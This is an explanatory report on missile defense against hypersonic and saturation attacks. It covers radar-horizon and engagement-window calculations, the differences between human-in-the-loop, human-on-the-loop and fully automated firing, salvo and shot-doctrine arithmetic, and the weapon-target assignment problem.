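# Hypersonic and saturation missile attacks and the automation of missile defense firing decisions

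## What does it mean to automate the decision to fire at a missile?

Missile defense means finding an attacking missile in flight and destroying it before it arrives, usually with another missile, called an interceptor. A defender can do this only during the engagement window, which opens when sensors track the missile accurately enough to fire on it and closes when an interceptor can no longer reach it in time. The decision to fire and the technical work surrounding the shot must both fit within this window. Weapons that fly fast, low or on unpredictable paths shorten it. In a saturation attack, more missiles or drones arrive together than the defense can engage in the time available. Each missile may leave as much time as before, but one crew has to divide that time among all of them.

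Since the Cold War, armed forces have dealt with missile attacks by giving more of the work to fire control, the sensors and software that track a target, choose an interceptor, compute the shot and guide it. Some analysts expect hypersonic weapons, which maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), to lead to more automation. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Sayler 2024), a report for the US Congress, repeats a suggestion that future command systems may need autonomous functions to keep up. Its source is a 2019 commentary-site article whose title calls the weapons "literally unstoppable", which is weak support for such a large claim. Whether the suggestion is right depends a good deal on which missile is coming and which part of the firing process the software takes over.

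### Four kinds of missile

A ballistic missile burns its rocket motor for the first minutes of flight, called the boost phase, and then coasts. A long-range missile does most of its coasting above the atmosphere, in the midcourse phase. The terminal phase begins when the warhead falls back into the air and typically lasts a few minutes, according to *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US science advocacy group. If the warhead can't steer, a computer can work out roughly where it will land from its position and velocity once the motor stops. Maneuverable reentry vehicles, developed in the 1960s, use the air to steer after reentry, either to hit more accurately or to dodge an interceptor.

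A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on the same kind of rocket. It then dives back into the upper atmosphere, pulls up and settles into a long, nearly level glide instead of coasting through space. It has no engine, so drag slows it all the way to the target, but the lift that holds it up also lets it turn along the way. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, hypersonic missiles fly at altitudes of 20 to 80 kilometers.

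Hypersonic cruise missiles are powered by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it at supersonic speed. A scramjet works only above about Mach 4, so a rocket has to bring the missile up to speed first. In *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, the technical analysts Wright and Tracy (2024) based their model of such a weapon on the X-51A, a US test vehicle that flew at about Mach 5 near 20 kilometers up, under engine power for three and a half minutes, in 2013. They found that jet-type fuels give too little energy for useful thrust above Mach 7 to 8. In mid-flight, these missiles can turn more sharply than gliders but less sharply than supersonic cruise missiles. They are also easier to stop near the target than the label "hypersonic" suggests, because a weapon needs to start its final dive at Mach 9 to 10 to evade the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor of the US Army's Patriot system.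 Wright and Tracy worked from US designs because little is public about the Russian and Chinese ones.

The subsonic cruise missile, in effect a small pilotless jet, is the slowest of these weapons. It takes hours to cover a distance that a rocket-boosted weapon covers in minutes. But it turns freely and can fly so low that the curve of the earth hides it from a surface radar until it is close, so it can also leave defenders only a short engagement window.

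The hypersonic types differ from other missiles in their flight path rather than their speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), all weapons on medium- and longer-range rockets can reach Mach 5, about a mile a second, and a glider would not outrun a ballistic warhead. US sensors would probably see the glider's booster launch, as they would any other, but nobody could then say with confidence where the glider was going. Ground radars detect it late because it flies low, and Sayler reports that the delay may leave time for only one intercept attempt, though the number depends on geometry and has to be worked out case by case. Satellites also have trouble tracking hypersonic targets, which a former Pentagon research chief quoted by Sayler described as 10 to 20 times dimmer than what the United States normally tracks from geostationary orbit. A paper from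 Air University (2026), the US Air Force's school for officers, adds that a glider crosses from one radar's field of view to the next too quickly for surface and airborne radars to track it continuously, and that this is a likely reason designers of new defenses rely on satellites in lower orbits.

Analysts disagree about how much hypersonic missiles help an attacker. Karako and Dahlgren's *Complex Air Defense* describes them as combining the speed of ballistic missiles with the maneuverability of cruise missiles, "leaving little time to react". Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which both sell interceptors, helped fund the study. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* is more skeptical. It agrees that hypersonic gliders fly below the reach of long-range interceptors that work above the atmosphere, but concludes that hypersonic missiles would probably survive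 no better than ballistic missiles with maneuverable warheads, unless the ballistic missiles faced highly effective long-range defenses. No likely US adversary had such defenses. The United States does have long-range interceptors, so a glider helps an attacker more against it than the comparison implies, and how much more depends on how good those interceptors are. Evidence from combat has not settled the question. Iran used its Fattah-II, which an article in The Cove classes as a glider, against Israel in March 2026, but the article warns that data on accuracy and interception are too scarce to separate performance from messaging.

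### The steps of an engagement

Whatever the missile, the defender has the same eight things to do.

1. Detect. A satellite registers the heat of a rocket motor, or a radar receives an echo.
2. Track. Software joins successive detections into a path and projects it forward.
3. Identify. A crew member or a program labels the track friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. US forces use an identification matrix for this, a logic tree that sorts each track by what the sensors and procedures show about it.
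4. Assign an interceptor. Fire control matches launchers to targets. The shot doctrine, a rule that commanders set beforehand, fixes how many interceptors go to each target and whether the crew checks the result before firing again.
5. Authorize. Someone with engagement authority, the right to order fire on a particular target, gives the order.
6. Launch, at the moment that the computed intercept requires.
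7. Guide. The radar sends corrections to the interceptor in flight, and the interceptor's own seeker usually takes over near the end.
8. Assess. Sensors check whether the target is still coming. If it is, and the window is still open, the defender can assign another interceptor.

Software can take over any of these without taking over the rest. Detection and tracking have long been automated, because no person could compute the tracks by hand in time. The US military's legal vocabulary makes the same distinction. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control over which targets it engages, even if its software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, draws the operator's attention to them, ranks the selected ones, times the shot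 and steers the munition. An "automated engagement" is accordingly one in which software authorizes the shot, so that no person orders that particular shot. A highly automated battery does not carry out automated engagements if its computers do everything else and then wait for a person's order to fire.

Air-defense commanders draw finer lines still. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the doctrine manual for US air and missile defense, a commander can hand out three permissions separately. Identification authority is the power to label a track. Commit authority is the power to make a unit get ready, for instance by sending a fighter into position or telling a battery to track and target. Engagement authority is the power to permit the shot, and commit authority does not include it. Even where one unit holds both, the manual treats the engagement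 decision as "separate and unique". A commander may push commit authority down to a regional or sector commander and keep engagement authority, so that a junior command does not escalate a conflict by accident. (The Joint Chiefs issued a new edition in April 2023, as the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records.)

If a battery has already tracked the target and assigned an interceptor, the human part of the engagement can be as little as saying a word or pressing a button. The delay a person adds is then the time it takes to understand the situation and reach whoever has the authority to fire, which may be a few seconds or much longer.

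The steps can be engineered separately, but how well one works depends on another. Authorization depends especially on identification. Aircraft carriers, Aegis warships (which carry a US Navy system that links radar, computers and missile launchers) and Patriot batteries can all identify tracks automatically. The Joint Chiefs say this reduces workload and speeds up identification in a saturated sky, but it risks fire on friendly aircraft or civilians and can label an enemy as friendly. In a mass attack, they add, a commander may have to accept less certain identification to reduce the risk that a missile gets through.

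When the commander sets the weapons control status to "free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, so the software's label largely determines whether they fire. An officer who presses the button still holds engagement authority, but he adds little judgment if he cannot independently check the label.

### One missile, handled three ways

Suppose a single cruise missile is flying toward an air base, and one battery in its path has thirty seconds to engage it, a round number chosen for illustration. Fire control has tracked the missile, labeled it hostile and assigned two interceptors to it. These steps are the same in all three ways of running the battery.

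With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves the engagement. The console shows an officer the proposed shot. If she approves it in the twelfth second, the interceptors launch. If she is busy with another track, or cannot reach the headquarters that holds engagement authority, the thirty seconds run out without approval and the missile hits the base.

With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The same officer sees the same track, but the launch goes ahead unless she halts it, so the battery still defends the base if she is distracted. But if the track is really a returning friendly jet, she has only the seconds before launch to notice, and perhaps a few more if the battery can destroy its own interceptor in flight.

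In fully automated mode, the system selects targets and fires without a person approving or supervising each shot. Someone turned the mode on earlier, perhaps only for a certain sector or type of target. That person made a judgment about a class of future targets, before the system was tracking the missile it fires at.

The first two cases differ in what happens when the crew does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system doesn't fire without approval, so an overloaded crew lets missiles through. A system with a human on the loop fires unless someone stops it, and an overloaded crew will let it fire at things it should have spared. Choosing between them partly means choosing which mistake to risk when people fall behind, and the better choice may well differ between a ship alone at sea and a battery beside a civil airport.

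The official categories match these cases only roughly. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis on the US law and policy site Just Security, matches human in the loop to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapon and human on the loop to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's term "autonomous" alone covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, since it means any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. A missile defense that a headline calls "autonomous" may therefore still have a crew that can veto a launch.

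The popular phrase "human in the loop" is not official either. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written by analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase never appears in the directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who had been the Pentagon official responsible for that revision, counts the supposed requirement for a human in the loop among the myths about US policy. The Congressional Research Service observes that the US definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. By that test, an old shipboard gun that fires on its own is autonomous, while a weapon that relies heavily on machine learning but waits for an order is not.

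An outsider therefore cannot tell from a system's design how a crew runs it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius attack drone. Its manufacturer, Anduril, presents it as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on each target. Many missile defenses also have a choice of modes, so an outsider needs to know both what a system can do and which mode the commander has ordered to judge how automated it is.

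NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a 2026 Bloomberg report, describes revised US targeting doctrine that makes the same distinction. The military says that in its current practice "a human initiates actions," and it envisions systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor, a move from in the loop to on the loop. However, the doctrine deals with choosing what to strike, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always stays in the loop for critical operational decisions.

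### Ship, theater and homeland

A warship usually defends itself and the vessels near it. The defense is layered, with fighters and long-range missiles farther out and jamming and rapid-fire guns close in. The people who authorize the shot are often aboard the target, and the right of self-defense applies to them directly, so the captain or the watch officers tend to hold engagement authority.

Theater defense protects air bases, ports, troops and cities in a region, mostly with land batteries such as Patriot and the higher-reaching THAAD. Commanders normally have more places to protect than batteries, so they keep a ranked list of what gets cover. The joint force commander normally delegates engagement authority to an area air defense commander, who may delegate it to regional or sector commanders. The sky is also crowded with friendly, allied and civilian aircraft, and the Joint Chiefs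 warn of a "patchwork" of identification methods when several nations fight together.

U.S. homeland missile defense has relied mainly on the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, a system of interceptors built to hit long-range ballistic missiles in space. Permission to fire them, called weapons release authority, originates with the President. Golden Dome, the broader shield that the United States began in 2025, would add interceptors that wait in orbit. Tingley (2026), in *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome*, reports that the Space Force has contracted with 12 companies for these interceptors, which would strike missiles during the boost, midcourse and glide phases, with a first demonstration due in 2028.

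## How much time does a hypersonic weapon leave the defender?

A crew that depends on its own radar can't track a missile well enough to fire on it until it rises above the horizon, so any estimate of the engagement window has to start from that moment.

### When the missile comes into view

Engineers estimate the radar horizon with a short formula:

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the greatest distance in kilometers at which the radar can detect the target, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in meters. A straight line from height h that just touches the earth's surface meets it at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the earth's radius, and the formula adds this distance for the radar to the same distance for the target. Air bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by treating the earth's radius as a third larger than it is, which raises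 the constant from 3.57 to 4.12.

For a ship whose radar stands 20 meters above the water, a glide vehicle at an altitude of 30 kilometers comes into view at about 730 kilometers. At 2.4 kilometers per second, roughly Mach 8 at that height, it would arrive in 305 seconds. A cruise missile skimming the sea at 10 meters comes into view at only about 31.5 kilometers. At 0.3 kilometers per second, a little below the speed of sound, it would arrive in 105 seconds. The cruise missile flies at one-eighth the glider's speed but leaves the crew about a third as much time.

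The figure for the glider is on the high side. The thin upper air bends radar waves less than the formula assumes, and with no bending the horizon would be about 630 kilometers away. Radars also have trouble detecting objects close to the horizon. A radar that could detect only objects more than two degrees above the horizon would first detect the same glider at about 480 kilometers. In a 2023 paper on whether existing defenses can stop gliders, Wright and Tracy estimated that ground radars would detect them at 400 to 500 kilometers, which they thought should still leave time to launch short-range interceptors.

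### The last moment to fire

The interceptor also needs time to fly. Suppose the crew wants to hit the glider 50 kilometers from the ship with an interceptor that averages 1.2 kilometers per second, or Mach 4, which is about what Wright and Tracy estimate for the US Navy's SM-6. The interceptor takes 42 seconds to get there. The glider covers 100 kilometers in that time, so the crew has to launch when the glider is still 150 kilometers out. If the radar can't hold a track good enough to fire on until the glider is within 400 kilometers, that leaves about 104 seconds to identify the glider, assign an interceptor and give the order to fire.

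The time left to the defender is (T − P)/v − P/u, where T is the distance at which a firing-quality track begins, P is the distance at which the interceptor meets the missile, v is the missile's speed and u is the interceptor's speed. In the table below, each glider row after the first changes one input.

| Case | Time left to decide |
|---|---|
| Glide vehicle at 2.4 km/s, track from 400 km, intercept at 50 km, interceptor at 1.2 km/s | 104 s |
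| Track begins at the 730 km horizon | 242 s |
| Track begins at 250 km | 42 s |
| Glide vehicle flies at 3.0 km/s | 75 s |
| Interceptor flies at 1.8 km/s | 118 s |
| Intercept at 100 km | 42 s |
| Subsonic sea-skimmer at 0.3 km/s, track from the 31.5 km horizon, intercept at 10 km, interceptor at 1.2 km/s | 63 s |
| The same sea-skimmer at 0.9 km/s (about Mach 3) | 16 s |

These figures are illustrative and describe a missile flying straight at the ship, with all speeds held constant. Real interceptors have to accelerate and later slow down, and the crew may want to intercept farther out or be willing to wait longer. The comparisons are more reliable than the individual numbers. The subsonic sea-skimmer leaves less time than the glider, even though its row is calculated as if the radar had a firing-quality track the moment the missile cleared the horizon. A supersonic sea-skimmer, a type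 of weapon that long predates the current interest in hypersonics, leaves far less time than either.

The distance at which tracking begins matters more than the speed of the interceptor. Making the interceptor 50 percent faster gives the crew 14 more seconds, but they lose 62 seconds if tracking begins 150 kilometers closer.

### What makes a glider hard to stop

The same ship would usually have much more warning of a ballistic missile. A ballistic missile with a range of 1,000 kilometers climbs to about 250 kilometers. If it is launched 1,000 kilometers from the ship, it rises above the radar horizon at an altitude of about 57 kilometers, early in its flight, and a powerful enough radar could track it from then on. The glider launched from the same place may also rise above the horizon briefly as it climbs, but it then drops back below and stays there until it is much closer.

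A defender can also predict a ballistic missile's target from its path, while a glider can keep turning. However, each turn slows the glider, because it stays up by aerodynamic lift and turning requires more lift, which adds drag.

A glider's lift has to support nearly all of its weight, though at these speeds the curve of its path around the earth carries a small part. Lift also produces drag, and the ratio of lift to drag largely determines how far the glider can go. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, estimated a ratio of 2.6 for the HTV-2, an experimental US glider that flew in 2010 and 2011. At that ratio, drag is a little over a third of the vehicle's weight, and a glider at Mach 8 slows by about 3.5 meters per second every second. If the glider in the first row of the table slowed at that rate from 400 kilometers inward, the crew would have about 124 seconds instead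 of 104.

The glider turns by banking, so that some of its lift pushes it sideways. It then has to drop into denser air to get enough lift to stay up, and the denser air slows it more. Wright and Tracy calculated the effect for a glider at Mach 10 that turns 30 degrees to one side and then back to its original heading. It ends up about 100 kilometers to the side of its original path, and the distance it glides before slowing to Mach 5 falls from 985 kilometers to about 565.

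A glider gives up a lot to sidestep 100 kilometers, but the move can defeat a defense made up of separate batteries. The interceptors that protect large areas do not work at a glider's altitude. Wright and Tracy calculate that their model glider would fly at 28 kilometers at Mach 5 and 38 kilometers at Mach 10. The long-range US interceptors, the ground-based ones for homeland defense and the Navy's SM-3, cannot hit anything below about 100 kilometers, because air friction heats their infrared sensors. THAAD has the same problem below 40 kilometers. That leaves terminal interceptors such as Patriot and SM-6, which engage the glider in its final dive and protect an area a few tens of kilometers in radius. When a glider is 400 kilometers away, several batteries may have to prepare for it without knowing which of them will need to fire. A ballistic missile with a maneuverable warhead can also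 shift its aim by hundreds of kilometers, though only after it reenters the atmosphere.

### The dispute over what gliders can do

In *Modelling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2020) simulated glider flights using data from the HTV-2 tests. They found that a glider takes longer to cross intercontinental distances than a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and faster than the usual one, and that gliders remain visible to early-warning satellites. The Union of Concerned Scientists, where Tracy worked, called the weapons "evolutionary" at best.

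Michael White, then the Pentagon's director for hypersonics, and several defense analysts responded to the model in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* (2021). White accepted the model's estimate that a glider would travel from Russia to the United States in 25 minutes, against 30 for an ordinary ballistic missile, but said that nobody was building gliders to save five minutes. His stronger objection was that detecting a glider is only part of fire control. A satellite may detect a glider's heat without locating it precisely or continuously enough to guide an interceptor, and a defender that loses a maneuvering target may not find it again. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, agreed that infrared detection was "not really in contention" and that the glider's advantage was being hard to shoot down.

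Tracy replied that existing satellites were good enough for warning, but granted that a defense needing to pinpoint the glider throughout its flight might justify more of them. That is a large concession, because the Pentagon wanted that kind of defense. The critics also complained that the HTV-2 was old and had never completed a full flight test. Tracy answered that he had seen no evidence of better designs, and that secret data nobody could examine settled nothing. Later US work gives him some support on this point. The glider that the US Army and Navy share is a cone, not a wedge like the HTV-2, and Wright and Tracy estimate its lift-to-drag ratio at about 2.2. If that estimate is right, their model overstates the performance of the American weapon, though it may not overstate that of the Russian and Chinese ones.

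In their 2023 paper, Wright and Tracy turned to the shorter-range weapons that White had said mattered more, and examined what it takes to hit one. An interceptor in the atmosphere turns using the lift on its body, as the glider does, and guidance engineers estimate that it must be able to turn two to three times as hard as its target. The force available for turning grows with the square of speed. Using estimates for a Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor and a wedge-shaped glider, Wright and Tracy found that the interceptor can turn hard enough only if it is at least as fast as the glider when they meet. They estimate the MSE's speed at Mach 6. Because a glider slows as it dives, it has to begin its dive at around Mach 10 to evade the MSE.

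By the same rule, the SM-6 in the ship example, at Mach 4, may be too slow to hit a Mach 8 glider reliably, no matter when in the 104 seconds the crew launches it. If so, the ship needs a better interceptor, and taking its officers out of the firing decision would not help.

Karako and Dahlgren's *Complex Air Defense*, the main study on the other side, is closer to this view than their funding and rhetoric might suggest. When they presented it in early 2022, Karako called defense against hypersonic missiles difficult but "ultimately, tractable". He also treated drag and heat as weaknesses to exploit, since a glider loses energy when a defender makes it maneuver. He said forward radars on the surface "can do a lot of good" even without satellites, but warned that the United States would have to be very selective about what it defends.

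The remaining disagreement is about what to build first. Karako described space sensors as the most important single element of the defense. Wright and Tracy argued in the online supplement to their paper that faster interceptors matter more, mainly because ground radars should detect gliders of this kind far enough away for interceptors to engage them. They also cited a US Missile Defense Agency animation in which ships defend an aircraft carrier group against gliders without needing satellites. In one case, a forward ship tracks the glider and passes the data back, so another ship can launch before its own radar has made contact. In another, the defending ship launches using its own radar's track. The animation is weak evidence of real performance. The disagreement is to some extent about what is being defended. Wright and Tracy's reasoning fits a carrier group, which can put radars out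 in front, but not a defender who wants to protect a whole region with few radars, where satellites would matter much more.

### Is the decision time "near zero"?

A 2023 paper by Wright and Tracy has ground radars detecting hypersonic gliders in time for a launch. Popular accounts often say that hypersonic weapons leave commanders almost no time to decide, and DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft*, from a Dubai conference on air power, says that they "compress decision timelines." *Hypersonic Aircraft* cites a 2023 work by Wright and Tracy among its sources for this claim, but their paper from that year gives it little support.

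Hypersonic weapons can reduce the time a defender has to prepare. According to Breaking Defense, a long-range strike in a regional war takes two hours or more with subsonic aircraft or cruise missiles, but 10 to 20 minutes with a hypersonic weapon. In two hours a defender can scramble fighters, reload launchers and move command posts, but in ten minutes it can do very little of this. Ballistic missiles have long arrived this quickly, however, and in Wright and Tracy's calculations those with maneuverable warheads on flattened paths often arrive sooner than hypersonic gliders. The engagement window also depends mostly on the defender's sensors rather than on total flight time. A sea-skimming missile may spend an hour in flight and still leave a ship about a minute to respond.

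In the example, the window for a single glider shrinks to zero if the firing-quality track begins at 150 kilometers. That could happen because of jamming, a radar pointed the wrong way, or a battery that spent the first minute deciding which track was real.

A crew that wants time for a second shot also has much less time to decide on the first. Suppose the crew will accept a final intercept as close as 20 kilometers and needs 10 seconds to assess the first attempt. With only one shot planned, they could wait 142 seconds before launching. To leave time for two, they must launch the first within 62 seconds. If the final intercept must happen at least 50 kilometers away, a 400-kilometer track leaves no time for a second attempt.

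Sixty-two seconds is tight but workable for a trained officer who already has the authority to engage and trusts the track's label. It may well be too short if she has to contact a headquarters and explain the situation to someone who has not been watching the screen. "Near zero" is therefore a fair description of the time available in some engagements, but not for hypersonic weapons as a class. These calculations also cover only one missile at a time, not a salvo.

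### Tracking from space

Satellites look down, so the horizon does not hide a glider from them. In the ship example, a firing-quality track that began at 1,000 kilometers would lengthen the window from 104 seconds to about 354, if the ship could launch and guide the interceptor using another sensor's data. The ship could still use a less precise track to point its radar.

Today's US early-warning satellites sit mainly in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where each one watches a fixed part of the earth. They have trouble tracking gliders, which is partly why the US Space Force's Space Development Agency is building a constellation in low orbit. A satellite that low keeps a given place in view for only about 10 minutes, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency. The Space Development Agency therefore needs many satellites,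 and it has to replace each one after about five years.

The constellation's wide-view infrared sensors search for missiles without outside direction. Its medium-view infrared sensors see a smaller area more precisely, and the wide-view satellites or other systems direct them to a target. Software on each satellite turns its images into a two-dimensional track, which gives the missile's direction but not its distance. Computers on the ground combine tracks from satellites at different angles into a three-dimensional track. An interceptor can use that track only if the whole chain, including the laser links that carry the data, works almost in real time.

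The agency had planned for its demonstration satellites to find and track advanced threats such as hypersonic weapons without outside prompting, but it replaced the planned demonstration with a series of smaller ones. An agency official told GAO that the satellites did track a short-range ballistic missile through its flight, which is useful but easier than tracking a turning glider. GAO rates the risk to the first operational batch, Tranche 1, as high.

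Deployment of the tracking satellites is also running late. Defense News' *Space Development Agency launches first operational satellites* (September 2025) reported that they would begin flying early in 2026. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX launches 21 SDA Tranche 1 data relay satellites* (2026) lists four Tranche 1 launches up to October 10, 2026, all carrying data-relay satellites, so none of the batch's 28 planned tracking satellites appears to be in orbit yet. According to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*, Tranche 1 should begin providing military capability in 2027.

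The next batch has 54 tracking satellites, some of which should produce data good enough for fire control. ExecutiveBiz's *Sierra Space Reaches Early Production Milestone on SDA Tranche 2 Tracking Layer* reports that launches are due to begin by April 2027. *Space Force agency awards tech companies $1.75 billion contract for missile warning* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the agency has ordered another 36 satellites for Tranche 3 as part of Golden Dome, half of them built for missile defense. They should be ready to launch by the end of 2028. GAO found that, under the agency's own plans, the constellation needs tracking satellites from all three batches, the relay satellites and the ground system to do everything intended. So for now, and probably for several more years, a ship facing a glider would have to rely mainly on radars and the older warning satellites.

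### The Glide Phase Interceptor

Better tracking would help more if the defender had an interceptor that could use it. The Missile Defense Agency is paying Northrop Grumman to develop the Glide Phase Interceptor, which would hit a glider during its long level flight, before it dives. Airforce Technology's *Northrop Grumman receives $475m contract to accelerate GPI programme* reports that the company is integrating the interceptor with the Aegis system on warships.

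An intercept in the glide phase could protect a larger area, but it makes the timing harder. If a new interceptor flies at 3 kilometers per second and meets the glider 200 kilometers from the ship, it has to launch when the glider is 360 kilometers away. The crew would have about 17 seconds to decide if the ship's own radar picked up the glider at 400 kilometers, and about 267 seconds if satellites tracked it from 1,000 kilometers. The longer-range interceptor therefore depends on satellites in a way the short-range one does not. Wright and Tracy add that a glide-phase interceptor would have to be considerably faster than current ones, because it would meet gliders before the dive slowed them, and that higher speed brings back the problem of heating.

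The interceptor's schedule has moved several times. In early 2022, at the launch of the CSIS study, Sayler reported that the Missile Defense Agency believed the program would provide some ability to intercept hypersonic weapons by the middle to late 2020s. Congress later ordered full operational capability by the end of 2032, with at least 12 interceptors available for tests by the end of 2029. In Defense News' *Reduced funding slows MDA's hypersonic interceptor development* (2025), the agency's director, Heath Collins, said that available funding would delay delivery to 2035. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Extra $475 Million Puts Hypersonic Interceptor Program Back on Track*, the extra money in 2026 brought the date forward to 2031 and raised the program's cost to $1.31 billion.

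Even 2031 looks ambitious. Airforce Technology gives 2028 as the target for the preliminary design review, an early check that the basic design is sound. Defense News puts each such stage at a year to a year and a half, so the detailed design may not be settled until 2029 or 2030. That would leave a year or two to build the interceptor and prove in flight that it can hit a maneuvering target.

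## Why do large salvos strain human control more than single fast missiles?

A large salvo strains human control because each missile adds a decision that the crew must make in the same short window. In the ship example, the crew had 104 seconds to decide about one glider. If an officer needs 10 seconds to read the console and approve the shot, she has more than a minute and a half to spare. A glider that flies a quarter faster cuts the window to 75 seconds, which still leaves her plenty of time. But if ten of the original gliders arrive together, approving the shots one after another takes 100 seconds, and she would run out of time before approving a shot at an eleventh.

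A salvo also uses up interceptors and the radar's capacity to guide them. Faster decisions don't increase that capacity and help only indirectly with the supply of interceptors, so the case for automating approval depends on which limit the defender reaches first.

### A hundred approvals

Ten seconds per approval is a round number for illustration, not a measurement. At that pace, 100 approvals take 1,000 seconds. If all 100 missiles arrive together and the window is about 100 seconds, the defense needs about ten operators working in parallel, or one approval that covers a whole group of targets. In general:

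operators needed = (number of missiles × seconds per approval) / window

The formula assumes that all the missiles' windows open and close together. If the same 100 missiles arrived evenly over 15 minutes, one operator could nearly keep up. Attackers therefore try to time their launches so that everything arrives at once, which may mean sending slow weapons hours before fast ones.

Adding operators creates a coordination problem. They have to divide the sky between them, or two may fire at the same missile while nobody fires at another. If each takes a sector and the attack comes from one direction, one operator has to handle most of the missiles.

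Approving tracks as a group is much faster than approving them one by one, but an officer who spends ten seconds on 100 tracks averages a tenth of a second on each. She can judge whether an attack is under way and whether the tracks as a whole look like missiles. She can't check each label, so if the software has labeled an airliner hostile, her approval covers the airliner too. The risk to civilians depends on how she defines the group. Approving every ballistic track heading for the base carries little risk, because ballistic missiles fly much higher and faster than airliners. Approving every slow, low track in a sector carries much more.

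### When the radar is the bottleneck

Adding operators or fully automating their decisions makes little difference if the radar has no capacity left. A radar divides its time between searching, tracking and sending corrections to interceptors in flight. Some interceptors home on radar energy reflected from the target, so the defender has to keep a beam on that target for the last part of the flight. Interceptors with their own radar seekers, such as SM-6 and PAC-3 MSE, free the defender's radar sooner.

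Suppose a battery can guide eight interceptors at once and each needs guidance for 40 seconds. In a 100-second window it can launch eight at the start, eight after 40 seconds and eight after 80, for a total of 24. If it fires two at each target, it engages 12 of the 100 missiles. Three operators taking 10 seconds per approval could authorize 30 engagements in that time, so replacing them with software would gain almost nothing. To engage more missiles, the battery needs another radar or interceptors that need less guidance.

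Launchers can also run out of interceptors. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* puts a THAAD battery at six launchers with eight interceptors each. At two interceptors per target, the battery can engage 24 missiles before soldiers have to reload.

### Firing twice, or firing and checking

No interceptor hits every time. If p is the probability that one interceptor destroys its target, and the defender fires n of them at the same missile, the chance that the missile gets through is

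leak probability = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each interceptor has a probability p = 0.7 of destroying its target, a missile has a 0.3 chance of getting past one interceptor and a 0.09 chance of getting past two. The shot doctrine determines how many interceptors the defender uses to reduce that chance to 0.09. The table gives average results for a salvo of 100 missiles.

| Shot doctrine | Interceptors fired | Missiles that get through |
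|---|---|---|
| One at each missile | 100 | 30 |
| Two at each missile, together | 200 | 9 |
| One at each, check, then one at each survivor | 130 | 9 |
| Three at each missile, together | 300 | 2.7 |
| One at each, check, then two at each survivor | 160 | 2.7 |

Checking the result of the first shot before firing a second gives the same protection with 70 fewer interceptors, because 70 of the first 100 shots have already worked. But leaving time for a second shot cut the time to decide on the first from 142 seconds to 62 in the ship example. An officer who decides at 100 seconds can still defend the ship, but only by launching both interceptors at once.

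Slow decisions increase the number of interceptors the defender uses before they increase the number of missiles that get through. At CSIS's estimate of $3.9 million per PAC-3 MSE, reproduced in Small Wars Journal (2026), the extra 70 interceptors would cost about $273 million in one raid. This is a better argument for fast approval than the claim that people can't react in time at all.

Firing, checking the result, and firing again also creates work for the crew. If someone has to authorize each launch, the 30 follow-up shots need 30 more approvals, or another 300 seconds of operator time. A commander can avoid most of this by letting each target's approval stand until the target is destroyed. The crew gives up little this way, since a miss doesn't change the judgment that the track was hostile.

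The formula assumes that the shots fail independently, which is often untrue. Suppose one missile in five carries a decoy that fools every interceptor of the same type, and each interceptor destroys an ordinary missile with probability 0.875. A single shot still works 70 percent of the time on average, but two shots at each of the 100 missiles now let about 21 through instead of 9. A crew that checks the result of the first shot before firing the second could switch to another type of interceptor, if it has one.

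### Which interceptor for which missile

The table treats every missile and interceptor as alike. A real raid mixes weapons that differ in speed and in the damage they would do, and the defender has several kinds of interceptor. Operations researchers call the general version the weapon-target assignment problem. In the notation of *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), aᵢ is the cost attached to target i, here the damage that missile i would do if it got through. The probability that one interceptor of type j destroys it is pᵢⱼ, and xᵢⱼ is the number of those interceptors fired at it. The defender chooses the xᵢⱼ to minimize

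expected damage = Σᵢ aᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The xᵢⱼ must be whole numbers, and the defender can't fire more interceptors of any type than it has. The product extends the leak formula to several types of interceptor, and the sum adds up the damage over all the missiles.

Assigning interceptors to missiles is hard because the value of each interceptor depends on what else the defender fires at the same missile, so a program can't score each pairing separately and add up the scores. With 20 different interceptors and 20 missiles, there are 20²⁰ ways to assign them, or about 10²⁶. The problem is also NP-complete, a result that *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) credits to Lloyd and Witsenhausen. This means that for every known method that guarantees the best answer, the worst-case computing time grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the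 Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) reported that no existing exact method could solve even a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets, and offered new methods.

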